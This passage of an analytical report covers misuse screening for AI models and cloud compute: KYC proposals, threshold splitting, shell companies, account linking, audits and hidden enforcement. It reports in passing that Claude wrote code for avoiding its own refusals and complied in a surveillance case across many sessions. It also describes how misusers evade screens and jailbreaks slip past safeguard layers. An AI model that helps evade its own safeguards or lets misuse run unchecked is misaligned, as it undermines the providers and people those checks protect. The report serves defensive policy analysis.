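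The companies also have their own interests. Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses of distillation, and in its February report it uses the accusations to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. The story of Zhipu giving up on Fable is good publicity for Fable. These claims may still be true, but outsiders can't check most of the account records behind them.

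Some of the most useful details are ones a company would have preferred not to publish. Anthropic disclosed that a banned operator was back within days, that Claude had written much of the code for avoiding its own refusals, and that in one surveillance case the model complied across many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic had little to gain by inventing these details. Outsiders have also corroborated parts of several cases. Microsoft, for example, described the same technique for attacking hotel guests that Anthropic attributes to a Russian espionage group. Such corroboration suggests that an operation existed, but it doesn't show how quickly its operators replaced a banned account.

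Anthropic came closer to an unselected sample when it searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A provider could study returns similarly by tracking every account it banned for serious misuse in a given month and publishing the share whose users it had recognised again after 7, 30 and 90 days. The sample would include users who never tried to return, although the figures would still miss anyone who came back unrecognised.

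## Identity checks: customer verification for compute and for AI models

People banned for misuse can return unrecognised if nobody checks who is opening the new account. A know-your-customer (KYC) check ties an account to a person or company, so that a provider can apply a ban to any new account they open. Banks have run such checks for decades. Cloud providers could run them on the customers who rent their chips, and AI companies could run them on the people who use their models.

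### How a check on compute customers would work

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) was the first full proposal for identity checks on compute customers. Providers would check only customers who use enough computing power to train a leading model. The paper measures computing power in operations, the individual calculations a chip performs, and suggests starting the threshold at about the number used to train GPT-4, a training run that cost an estimated $50 million. Cloud providers charge for each hour a chip runs, so they can work out a customer's total without looking at its code or data.

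The provider would track this total, with internal warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. It would collect the customer's registration documents, tax number and list of directors, and check them against government registries. It would also identify the customer's beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it. The customer would have to explain in general terms what the computing power was for. If the provider hadn't finished these checks when the customer reached the threshold, it would cut off the customer's access.

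Providers would record each approval and refusal but report only customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the US government. Some of the suggested warning signs are much easier to manipulate than others. A customer can change where its internet traffic appears to come from much more easily than it can replace its directors or invent a credible source of funding.

Egan and Heim expected the scheme to cover only a handful of models at first, which would keep it cheap. US financial institutions, by contrast, spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, according to a figure they cite. But a scheme this small misses any misuse that needs little computing power. They acknowledge that some specialised models already raise concerns about biochemical weapons without needing massive amounts of computing power. Their proposal also leaves out the computing power used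 to run finished models.

### The rule proposed in 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a much broader check, which would require US cloud providers to identify every foreign customer before opening an account, even for a free trial and however little computing power the customer wanted. Customers whose beneficial owners were all American would be exempt once the provider had confirmed their ownership. The text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024).

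The provider would record the customer's name, address, contact details and means of payment, and the IP address and time of each login. It would keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. Foreign resellers would have to run the same checks. A provider that knew a reseller had failed to fix a problem would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

Each year the provider would describe its checks to the Commerce Department and state how many foreign customers' accounts it had not verified. It would also explain how it stopped people who had failed verification from opening new accounts. A separate duty would cover foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department would decide later which models counted, according to *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the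 law firm Morrison Foerster.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The 2024 proposal has not become law, so US cloud providers still have no general legal duty to verify their customers. In February 2026, FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) listed no final version. The proposal rested on two executive orders, and President Trump revoked one, Executive Order 14110, in January 2025. The White House (2025) still cited the other, Executive Order 13984, in a notice that March.

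The rule in force covers fewer customers. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) was issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, and took effect on 19 November. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Exporters and data centres have to investigate who owns or controls their customers. Data centres that already served such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

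Before this rule, a Chinese company that couldn't import a restricted chip could still use one over the internet. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export controls didn't cover remote computing, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule covers restricted chips wherever the data centre is. But it depends on where the customer or its parent is based, so a criminal group based in France could rent the chips without triggering it.

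The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission if training takes more than 10^25 operations. It does not require the cloud provider to verify the developer.

| | Egan and Heim | 2024 US proposal | US rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Not adopted | Not final | In force |
| Customers covered | Any above the threshold | All foreign customers | Those based in, or with a parent in, an embargoed country or Macau |
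| What triggers the check | Total operations used | Opening an account | Processing capacity supplied |
| What the government learns | Which customers are high-risk | How providers check customers, and who trains certain models | Who is applying for a licence |

### Splitting a project to stay below a threshold

A published compute threshold gives customers an exact number to stay below. Suppose providers must verify any customer who reaches 10^26 operations, and a company needs 1.2 × 10^26 but wants to avoid the check. It can buy 3 × 10^25 from each of four providers. Each purchase is only 30% of the threshold, so no provider has to verify the company.

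| Providers used | Operations bought from each | Share of the threshold | What each provider notices |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 120% | A customer it must verify |
| 2 | 6 × 10^25 | 60% | A 50% warning |
| 3 | 4 × 10^25 | 40% | Nothing |
| 4 | 3 × 10^25 | 30% | Nothing |

The 50% warning makes the company use three providers instead of two, which may not be much of an obstacle. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would force it to use at least 13, but providers would then have to verify many more honest customers.

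In strategic classification terms, the manipulation cost is whatever the company loses by splitting the work. Egan and Heim expect this to be high for training, because the chips have to exchange data quickly and work best in one large cluster. Orders this large also usually involve negotiating with a sales team. Egan and Heim predict that few customers will be near the threshold, since most will use far less computing power or far more. That seems right for customers with no reason to avoid the check, but those with a reason may gather just below a published threshold, as Colombian families did once officials had the formula for the welfare score.

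Suppose a training run costs $100 million with one provider and $120 million when split among four. An honest company is unlikely to pay the extra $20 million just to avoid an identity check, but a company that expects to fail the check might. Splitting would therefore be a useful warning sign if anyone could see it, though honest companies also use several providers to get better prices or guard against failures. Splitting would be a weaker sign if new methods made it cheaper to train a model across distant sites.

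The threshold can also become outdated. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed, the company could train the same model with 6 × 10^25 operations from a single provider and stay below the threshold. Egan and Heim therefore want the government to review the number regularly. The count can also make a model look larger than it is. They estimate that developing a model may take two to four times as many operations as the final training run, so a developer whose final run used 3 × 10^25 could reach 1.2 × 10^26 in total and face a check meant for much larger models.

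The November 2026 rule measures computing capacity instead of total use. Its threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For 16-bit numbers, the threshold is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Chips with that capacity would need more than four years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers much smaller projects than a threshold of 10^26 operations would.

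The rule also adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites connected so that they work as one. This makes splitting harder for anyone training a large model, because training across several sites requires the connections that cause the rule to count them together. It offers less protection against someone running copies of a finished model, since the copies don't need to communicate. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to assess whether the rule would combine them, and whether to keep the computing power that serves customers from the listed countries separate.

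### What happened with cash reporting

Banking has long shown how people respond to a published threshold. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Egan and Heim, drawing on a 2010 legal history by Courtney Linn, say that regulators didn't enforce this rule from 1972 to 1985 and that few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Banks then filed many more reports, and customers increasingly tried to avoid them by splitting their cash across several accounts or days, known as structuring.

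The timing suggests that people adapted mainly because of enforcement. The $10,000 reporting threshold had been public for years, but it mattered little to customers while banks ignored it. The history doesn't show what share of customers structured their deposits or how much money escaped reporting, so it can't be used to predict how much compute customers would hide.

Splitting cash is also much easier than splitting a training run. Someone with $45,000 can make five deposits of $9,000 and lose only time, whereas dividing a training run among providers may make it slower and more expensive. A compute threshold should therefore be harder to evade than the cash threshold, at least for training.

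US law makes structuring a crime even when the money comes from a legal source. This adds a penalty to the manipulation cost, as in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model of verification. The 2024 cloud proposal, which would have let the government restrict certain foreign customers' access, similarly defined a transaction to include any arrangement designed to evade those restrictions. Such a penalty deters people only if someone can detect the splitting, and no single provider can do that from its own records.

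### Shell companies, subsidiaries and resellers

The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that buys Nvidia's chips, shows how hard it can be to find out who is using the chips. The US Commerce Department put the company on a trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, and US authorities allege that it diverted advanced chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Singapore is still investigating.

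Megaspeed has denied breaking the law. It said in a December 2025 statement that US and Malaysian authorities and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of violations, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). After the blacklisting, it said it was investigating whether it had complied with export controls, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026).

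Counting the chips in a building doesn't show an inspector who uses them remotely. ReporterWorld's *Nvidia chip network* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a network of companies that allegedly supplied Nvidia computing capacity to Chinese customers. This is a different allegation from moving the chips to China. According to Wiley Rein, export controls did not bar remote access before November 2026, though Morrison Foerster notes that BIS now makes contestable claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements.

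The case also moved slowly. The Commerce Department began investigating in late 2024, according to China Money Network, about two years before the blacklisting. If investigations usually take two years and a determined buyer needs six months to set up a new company, then by the formula for repeated bans the buyer would have access 80% of the time. Faster investigations would reduce that share, as would any check that made a new company harder to set up or easier to connect with the old one.

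Megaspeed was incorporated in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). A provider that searched only for a company's current name could miss records under an earlier one, so the 2024 proposal would have required every name under which a business had operated.

The November rule classifies a subsidiary by its ultimate parent, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese however many companies stand between them. But this test alone would miss a reseller that had no Chinese owner and sold only to Chinese customers. The rule therefore also covers computing power that reaches a restricted company indirectly, which means a data centre operator has to know who its customers' customers are.

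People can also avoid the threshold in beneficial-ownership checks. If five partners each own 20% of a company, all of them are below the 25% test. Egan and Heim's scheme and the 2024 proposal therefore both cover anyone with substantial control as well, though control is harder to prove than a shareholding. Egan and Heim suggest a government team could investigate some companies itself and make spot checks, which is realistic only while the number of large customers stays small.

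Pooled records would let providers add up purchases that look harmless separately. Whether this exposes a split project depends on what the records contain.

| What providers share | One company buys from four providers | Four shell companies each buy from one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Hidden | Hidden |
| Company names and totals | Visible | Hidden |
| Verified owners and totals | Visible | Visible if the owner is genuine |

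A check that starts only at the threshold can't provide the information in the last row of the table, because nobody has verified who owns the customers below the threshold. Egan and Heim suggest a tiered system, with a light check for all customers of US cloud providers and a thorough one for the largest. With pooled records, this system would work much better than either check alone.

Competition law may limit what rival companies can share. Egan and Heim point out that US authorities have approved of sharing information about cyber threats, and they recommend similar guidance for compute. They also mention private set intersection, which lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. Under the 2024 proposal, membership of a data-sharing group would have counted in favour of a provider that wanted an exemption from the identity rules. That could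 have been self-defeating, since an exempt provider wouldn't have to collect the identity records that make sharing useful.

### Identity checks for access to models

Anthropic concludes from its 2026 biology cases that AI companies need identity checks even though, unlike cloud providers, they can see what customers ask for. It argues that a classifier can't determine intent in dual-use work. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic investigated further because the people involved had a link to a military institute.

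Suppose 1,000 people send the same request about altering a virus, and ten of them plan to misuse the answer. A classifier given only the text has to treat them all alike. Suppose also that 700 of the honest researchers, but only one of the ten misusers, can prove that they work for an established laboratory.

| Policy | Honest researchers refused | Misusers helped |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answer everyone | 0 | 10 |
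| Refuse everyone | 990 | 0 |
| Answer only those with a verified employer | 290 | 1 |

Verification is the best policy here if helping one misuser is between about 32 and 700 times as harmful as refusing one honest researcher. If it is less harmful, the company should answer everyone. If it is more harmful, even one misuser who passes verification does too much harm, and the company should refuse everyone. Identity checks are therefore most useful for capabilities that are dangerous but not catastrophic.

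Trusted access programmes such as OpenAI's Daybreak work on this principle. Daybreak also monitors its verified users, which matters because a genuine employee can still have harmful plans.

The biology cases also show the limits of the argument. The people who used the chikungunya platform were working scientists, so a check limited to scientific credentials would have admitted them. A stricter check would have had to cover their institution, their country and their plans for the results. An AI company can verify a customer's institution and country fairly well, but it usually has to take the customer's word about their plans.

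### Stolen and rented identities

A misuser can pass an identity check by using someone else's identity. Criminals already have large supplies of stolen personal data. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that took more than 300,000 national identity records, along with registry data on over half a million companies, from one North African government authority. Anthropic does not report that anyone used these records to open AI accounts, but identity checks on people and businesses rely on this kind of information.

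A live selfie makes stolen documents less useful, because the face has to match the photograph. It does little against a rented identity, where a real person completes the check and then hands over the account. That person may not know what the account is for.

Having to rent identities burdens large operations more than small ones. Suppose each rented identity costs $200. A lone misuser who needs one account pays $200, but a reseller network that loses 500 accounts a day would pay $100,000 a day to replace them. The provider can also refuse to verify the same person twice, so a network would eventually have to recruit more widely. Someone using a stolen API key doesn't need to rent an identity, because the account's owner has already passed the check.

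### Privacy, exclusion and wrongful bans

A provider that stores passports and face scans for identity checks gives thieves another target, and customers can't change their faces or dates of birth after a breach. The 2024 proposal called for encryption or similar protection, but it would also have required a log of when and from where each foreign customer connected. Egan and Heim's scheme is less intrusive because it covers few customers and relies on billing data. People may also be less willing to ask AI models about their health, legal problems or politics under their real names.

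In October 2026, holders of Russian passports complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had banned them after identity checks, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026). The users said Claude had required them to photograph a document and scan their faces through a service called Persona, and that the ban came immediately after they uploaded a Russian passport. One said he lived in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, and had paid for a subscription two days earlier. Others said they lived in Georgia or Armenia.

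The cause of these bans is unclear. Anthropic had not commented when Meduza published its article, and Anthropic's policy lists supported countries without mentioning nationality. One user published a letter that attributed his ban to "a large number of signals" that staff had reviewed, so his passport may not have been the only reason. Some people with Chinese passports reported passing the check, although Anthropic doesn't support China either. The complaints also don't show how many Russian passport holders passed, because people who pass have little reason to post about it.

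If a provider treated a passport as evidence of where someone lives, it would misjudge some people who have moved abroad. Meduza reports that the bans affected even people outside Russia who had no residence permit elsewhere. Such a person could be living legally in a supported country on a temporary visa. In the theory of social burden, an honest person either does what is needed to meet the requirement or gives up. But an honest Russian citizen can't change nationality just to use a chatbot, while a misuser may be willing to use a false document.

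Some users reportedly lost access as soon as they uploaded a passport, so they could easily guess the reason, correctly or not, and share it. A provider that wanted to hide its rule could delay the decision, but honest customers would then wait longer without knowing what had gone wrong. A clear explanation and an appeal to a person who can accept other proof of residence would help them more. One banned user wrote on X that his appeal had failed.

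Google's mistaken bans in November 2026 are not evidence about misuse screening, because they came from systems meant to prevent account hijacking.

### What a leak does to an identity check

Leaking the rules usually weakens an identity check less than a content check, because most of an identity check's rules are already public. Suppose access is worth $300 to a misuser and a rented identity costs $200. The misuser will rent one whether or not the remaining rules are secret. If the identity costs $400, a lone misuser will give up even after reading every rule, though several sharing an account could still afford it.

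Knowing the rules can make a content check much easier to evade. A misuser who learns which wording a classifier misses can use it with almost no effort and share it with others. If a misuser shares the rules of an identity check, others learn what they need to pass it but still have to obtain it.

Some parts of an identity check benefit from secrecy, such as the signs of forgery a provider looks for. The compute threshold is unusual for part of an identity check because customers can try to stay below it by splitting their purchases among providers. Hiding the threshold would make splitting riskier, but customers and providers need it to know when the law applies.

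For an identity check, a leak of the evidence customers use to pass is more serious than a leak of the rules. A provider can train a new classifier if the old one leaks, but birth dates in a stolen database can't be changed. The provider then has to require something the thieves don't have, such as a live face scan or confirmation from an employer, and honest customers have to provide it too.

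## Which screening designs survive a leak

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published part of a misuse screen in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The document advises AI companies to compare each account's usage with its subscription, and to look for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage and customers with the throughput of a large enterprise. The companies that the agencies accuse of distillation can read the same advice. It gives no thresholds, so they can learn what to change but not by how much.

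If the thresholds leaked too, misusers would know every feature that a provider's account monitor measures and the score that triggers action. They still wouldn't have a copy of the monitor or a new way to fake the features. Some screening designs would still work almost as well after this leak, while others would stop working at once.

### Features that are costly to fake

Misusers who know the rule will change whichever features they can change with the least effort or loss. A distiller could easily keep usage low on a new account for a few days, but cutting its total usage would mean giving up data it wants. A rule that gives more weight to total usage than to early bursts should therefore lose less accuracy if it leaks.

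Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how much weight a rule should put on a feature that people can partly fake. They assume that everyone knows the rule. In their model, the screener sees

x = η + mβγ

Here η is the value a person would show if nothing depended on it, γ is their skill at gaming, β is the weight the rule puts on the feature, and m is how easy the feature is to manipulate. The screener wants to know η but sees only x. As in the Kenyan experiment, it can't subtract the gaming without knowing each person's skill.

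If η and γ vary independently, each with variance 1, and m = 1, the average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴, where β⁴ is the distortion from gaming.

| How the screener chooses the weight | Weight | Error once people game the rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Assumes nobody will game it | 1 | 1.00 |
| Retrains until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |
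| Ignores the feature | 0 | 1.00 |

A screener that assumes nobody will game the rule does no better here than one that ignores the feature. Retraining removes most of the damage, and committing to a lower weight removes a little more. Frankel and Kartik proved that, under their assumptions, the best weight is always lower than the one where retraining settles. Lowering the weight slightly from there sacrifices almost no accuracy on the current data but noticeably reduces gaming. The screener then has to keep the lower weight, because retraining on data collected at a weight of 0.59 would raise it to 0.74 and bring the gaming back.

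Publishing the committed rule does no harm in this model, because people knew it from the start. But a shared tool for faking the feature would do a lot of harm. If the tool raised m to 3, the error at a weight of 0.59 would rise to 1.26, which is worse than ignoring the feature. The provider could reverse part of that increase by cutting the weight to 1/3, which would lower the error to 0.56.

The lower weight hurts honest users because their good records count for less than they should. Competition may also make the commitment hard to keep. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank deliberately underusing credit data is at a disadvantage to its rivals, and suggest that government intervention could help.

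### Linking accounts to one organisation

An organisation will find it hard to reduce its total usage, but it can easily reduce the usage on each account by spreading the work over more accounts. If the leaked threshold is 500 exchanges a day per account, a distiller that wants a million exchanges a day can stay below it with just over 2,000 accounts. The provider can counter this by identifying which accounts belong together and applying the threshold to their combined usage.

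Anthropic used several kinds of evidence to connect accounts to the three labs it named in February 2026. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic also checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against its public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

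Some of these signals would survive a leak better than others. A distiller willing to spend more can vary its payment methods and timing. Hiding the campaign's purpose is much harder, because the distiller still needs a huge number of answers about the same narrow skill. Anthropic describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts.

Acting on the whole group also makes each discovery far more expensive for the distiller. Suppose its 2,000 accounts cost $20 each. It loses $200 a day if the provider finds and bans ten accounts a day, but $40,000 at once if one discovery exposes them all. A distiller that knew about the links could divide its accounts into 20 unconnected groups, cutting the loss from each discovery to $2,000. But it would then have to maintain 20 separate operations, so the design keeps some value as long as separation is expensive.

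OpenAI now works this way, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). It bans entire networks of linked accounts, thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts a week, and its ban rate rose sharply in the summer of 2026. OpenAI says it wants distillers to get less material, more slowly and at a higher price. The number of bans can't show whether it is succeeding, because a network that replaces its accounts quickly also creates more accounts to ban.

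Honest customers can lose access through association. Colleagues in one office may share a payment card, a network connection and working hours, so several links between two accounts can all have the same innocent explanation. Reseller networks also serve ordinary customers, who lose access along with the distiller when the provider bans the network. Real students and small companies now face more checks too, because Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited most often.

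If the known links stop working, the provider has to find others, which is easier if it investigates each group thoroughly before banning it.

### Random audits

A provider can also choose some accounts at random, whatever their scores, and investigate them closely. Misusers who have learned the threshold can keep their scores below it, but that doesn't lower their chance of being chosen.

Whether the lottery deters them depends on simple arithmetic. If a misuser keeps the gain from an act even when caught, the act stops being worthwhile when

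chance of being caught × loss if caught ≥ gain from the act

Suppose each act of misuse gains $5.

| What a caught misuser loses | Share of acts the provider must catch |
|---|---:|
| An account that cost $20 | 25% |
| A rented identity that cost $200 | 2.5% |
| A verified identity worth $2,000 to them | 0.25% |

Raising the loss from $20 to $2,000 lets the provider catch a hundredth as many acts and still deter the misuser. But the loss has to be the misuser's own. Someone who pays $200 for a stolen identity risks $200, however much the identity is worth to its real owner. Someone using a stolen API key risks almost nothing, so no catch rate would deter them. The catch rate needed also rises in proportion to the gain, so an act worth $500 needs a catch rate of 25% even when the misuser stands to lose $2,000.

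The catch rate also depends on how much of the misuse they examine investigators recognise. If they recognise half, a catch rate of 0.25% requires auditing 0.5% of acts. If the leak helped misusers disguise their work, so that investigators recognised only a tenth, the provider would have to audit 2.5% to keep the same catch rate. The leak would reduce recognition less if investigators checked facts outside the account, for example by calling the customer's employer.

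Leaking the audit rate may not matter. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti note that people respond to what they think the rate is. If a provider hides its rate and people underestimate it, the same spending on audits deters fewer of them. Secrecy could still help if people dislike uncertainty or influence each other's beliefs, but the model leaves out both possibilities. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also show that a uniform audit rate deters the people with the most to lose first, so the remaining misusers will tend to be those with disposable accounts. Audits can be working even if some misuse remains, since deterring everyone may cost more than it is worth.

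#### Whom to audit

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, worked out how to allocate a limited number of audits. In their model, a social services agency scores applicants partly on its own records and partly on what they report about themselves, and gives a benefit to everyone above a threshold. The agency publishes its scoring formula and audit policy, so applicants know the rules from the start, as they would after a complete leak.

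Some reports must be true, because nobody with the same records could have gained by lying. Others must be false, because they contradict what the agency knows is possible. The rest are suspicious. Estornell and colleagues proved that the agency should never audit reports that must be true, always audit those that must be false, and audit all suspicious ones at the same rate.

Equal rates are best because applicants in this model can tell any lie equally easily. Suppose the agency can make 50 audits and has 200 suspicious reports. Auditing at equal rates gives each report a 25% chance of an audit. If the agency used all 50 audits on the 100 reports with the highest scores, liars would choose claims that put them in the other 100, which would never be audited. With equal rates, no lie is safer than another, and a 25% rate removes the incentive to lie if a caught liar loses the benefit and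 pays a fine of at least three times its value.

If the agency can't audit, it can get truthful reports only by ignoring what applicants say about themselves. Audits therefore let it use information that would otherwise be worthless. But even an agency using the best possible audit policy may not know whether it deters everyone from lying. The researchers proved that determining whether any audit policy can remove the incentive to lie is computationally intractable in general, even with two applicants.

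The model allows one report per person, but a reseller network could open many accounts. If it added 800 suspicious accounts to the original 200, the same 50 audits would cover 5% of them instead of 25%. To keep the audit rate near 25%, the provider would have to increase its audit budget fivefold, or link the new accounts and audit them as one customer.

#### The cost of audits to honest users

Suppose there are a million honest acts, every audit of real misuse succeeds, and 1% of audits of honest acts wrongly condemn someone. At the 25% rate, the provider audits 250,000 honest acts, and 2,500 people each lose a $20 account. At the 0.25% rate, it audits 2,500, and 25 people each lose an identity worth $2,000. The total loss is $50,000 either way. The lower rate requires a hundredth as many audits, but it concentrates the harm on a few people who may find it very hard to recover.

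Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's case for frequent checks and mild penalties assumes that the harm of a false accusation grows faster than the penalty. If that harm grows with the square of the penalty, the best penalty doesn't depend on how much people gain by faking. If misuse becomes more profitable, society does better if the provider checks more often rather than punishing more severely. More frequent checks also mean that investigators read more conversations from innocent people.

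### Security games

A provider can't investigate every use, so it has to decide which kinds to check most often. Stackelberg security games model this problem. A defender commits to a probability of protecting each target, and an attacker who knows those probabilities chooses which target to attack.

Suppose a review team can check one of two queues each day. Misuse is worth $900 to the misuser in queue A and $300 in queue B, and a review prevents the whole gain.

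| How the team chooses | Misuser's best target | Expected gain |
|---|---|---:|
| Always reviews A | B | $300 |
| Reviews each queue half the time | A | $450 |
| Reviews A on 75% of days and B on 25% | Either | $225 |

The third policy leaves the misuser with no good target. It still works if the odds leak, because the calculation assumed that the misuser knew them. A leak of the daily schedule would be much worse, because the misuser could attack whichever queue the team was ignoring and gain $450 on average, twice as much. The provider can recover by drawing a new schedule, which is much faster than training a new detector.

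Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose applying such games to AI oversight. The Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have already used them to plan patrols. Kim and colleagues suggest three uses in AI:

- checking the human feedback that developers train models on, which dishonest contributors might corrupt
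- assigning reviewers to subjects such as medicine, law and coding when testing a model
- deciding which model should handle which task, given that attackers may look for the weakest

None of these is a screen for customers, though the method for assigning reviewers could carry over fairly directly to account investigations. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that attackers won't see the whole audit policy in practice, but assume they do because a policy that withstands a partial leak is likely to withstand milder conditions.

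The paper contains no experiments and calls for others to build testbeds. The largest obstacle may be getting the numbers that the example assumed. An airport has a fixed list of terminals to protect, but an AI model has an open-ended range of uses, and nobody knows exactly what each kind of misuse is worth to a misuser. If misuse in queue B were really worth $900, the 75% policy would give the misuser an expected gain of $675 there.

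### Delayed and hidden enforcement

A provider can also try to hide which act it detected. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes how Facebook did this while checking 25 billion user actions a day. In the paper's account, the attacker is ahead until the defender has a response ready, and the defender is then ahead until the attacker notices and changes method. Facebook tried to shorten the first period by responding quickly and to lengthen the second by hiding the response. For instance, suspected phishers could still see their own messages, but their intended victims couldn't.

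Delaying bans, or issuing them in batches, is a cruder way to hide the response. Suppose a misuser tries five variations of a method each day and the provider bans the account at the end of the week. The misuser has then tried 35 variations and can't tell which one caused the ban. But a network that tries each variation on a separate $20 account can see which accounts last, for $700 in total. Delay therefore protects much better against individuals than against organised groups.

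Delaying bans also lets misuse continue. If an account commits ten acts of misuse a day and the provider issues bans once a week, the average detected account continues for another 3.5 days and commits 35 more acts. At $5 each, these acts are worth $175 to the misuser, far more than the account cost, so even detecting every misuser on the first act would no longer deter them. The same delay hardly weakens deterrence if the misuser stands to lose a $2,000 identity, because the required catch rate rises only from 0.25% to about 0.27%.

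Some harm grows during the wait. Stein and colleagues describe a phishing attack in which each captured account helped capture others, and Facebook's system detected it only in the eighth hour. They argue that a rule with a 2% false positive rate today, when the attack affects 1,000 users, is better than one with a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. In their example, waiting for the more accurate rule would raise mistakes from 20 to 1,000.

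Once the features and threshold are public, delaying bans has almost no benefit, because misusers already know what the delay was meant to hide. The provider should act immediately on the leaked signals and save delayed bans for new ones. Even without a leak, delay is hard to justify for the most dangerous requests, since a single answer could do the damage.

The joint advisory recommends that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, a form of hidden enforcement. This would make the stolen data less useful, and each distiller would have to work out whether its data was sound. But altered answers are harder to hide than Facebook's enforcement, because a phisher often can't tell whether a victim saw the message, while a model's customer receives the altered answer and can test it. NSA, CISA and FBI report that the Chinese companies already use sophisticated quality checks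 to detect such countermeasures. An honest developer who triggers the detector may have no such checks and could build on a wrong answer. Anthropic met strong objections when it silently sent some requests to a weaker model, and deliberately altered answers could do more harm.

### Layers and alternative routes

Providers can limit the damage from any one leak by using several checks that rely on different features. Suppose each of three checks stops 90% of misusers and their failures are independent. Of 1,000 misusers, one gets through all three. If a leak makes one check useless, ten get through. If all three checks rely on the leaked features, all 1,000 get through.

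Even a small chance that all the layers fail together can matter more than how accurate each layer is. If one leak has a 5% chance of defeating all three, the expected share of misusers who get through rises from 0.1% to about 5.1%. Making each layer more accurate would barely change that figure. The provider would do better to replace one layer with a check that depends on different information, even if the new check is somewhat less accurate.

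In the safety case that Clymer and colleagues describe, a hypothetical developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers on both requests and answers, checks users' identities, and issues bans that can lead to a report to the police. It adds newly discovered jailbreaks to the training data shared by the assistant and the classifiers, and updates both every 24 hours. The developer can therefore recover quickly from any method it knows about, but a method missing from the shared data could get past several layers at once. Besides offering rewards for jailbreaks, the developer buys them on the black market when their price falls to what a novice might spend. It tests bans separately from the other safeguards, so these tests wouldn't reveal a leak that weakened both.

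Layers that fail independently also refuse more honest users. If each of three layers wrongly refuses 1% of them, and the mistakes fall on different people, nearly 3% of honest users are refused. Three nearly identical layers would refuse only about 1%, but a single leak could defeat them all. The provider can refuse fewer honest users by letting a single layer slow an account or request more information, and refusing only when a second layer agrees. This gives up some protection, because a misuser then has to fool only two of the three layers to avoid refusal.

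Extra layers of screening don't help if the misuser can go around them. According to the joint advisory, Chinese AI companies reach American models directly, through cloud providers and through resellers, and switch automatically when one route stops working. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti analyse a similar case, in which a person has several routes to faking a score and gives up only when none is worth trying. Suppose there are two routes, and the gain from each is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the loss from being caught. Checking half the cases on each route deters a quarter of these people. Checking every case on one route and none on the other takes the same effort but deters nobody.

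Choosing which routes to check is NP-hard when routes overlap and the number of checks is fixed. The problem can be solved efficiently if the provider can instead pay for every check that is worth its price. A provider that sells through several channels may therefore gain more from a flexible budget than from a better way to divide a fixed one.

Another layer reduces what misusers gain if they get in. OpenAI now shows only a summary of its models' reasoning. In an experiment reported by 新智元, OpenAI trained copies of the same base model on either the full reasoning or the summaries and final answers. The copies trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. This protection doesn't depend on a secret rule, because knowing that OpenAI hides the reasoning doesn't let anyone see it.

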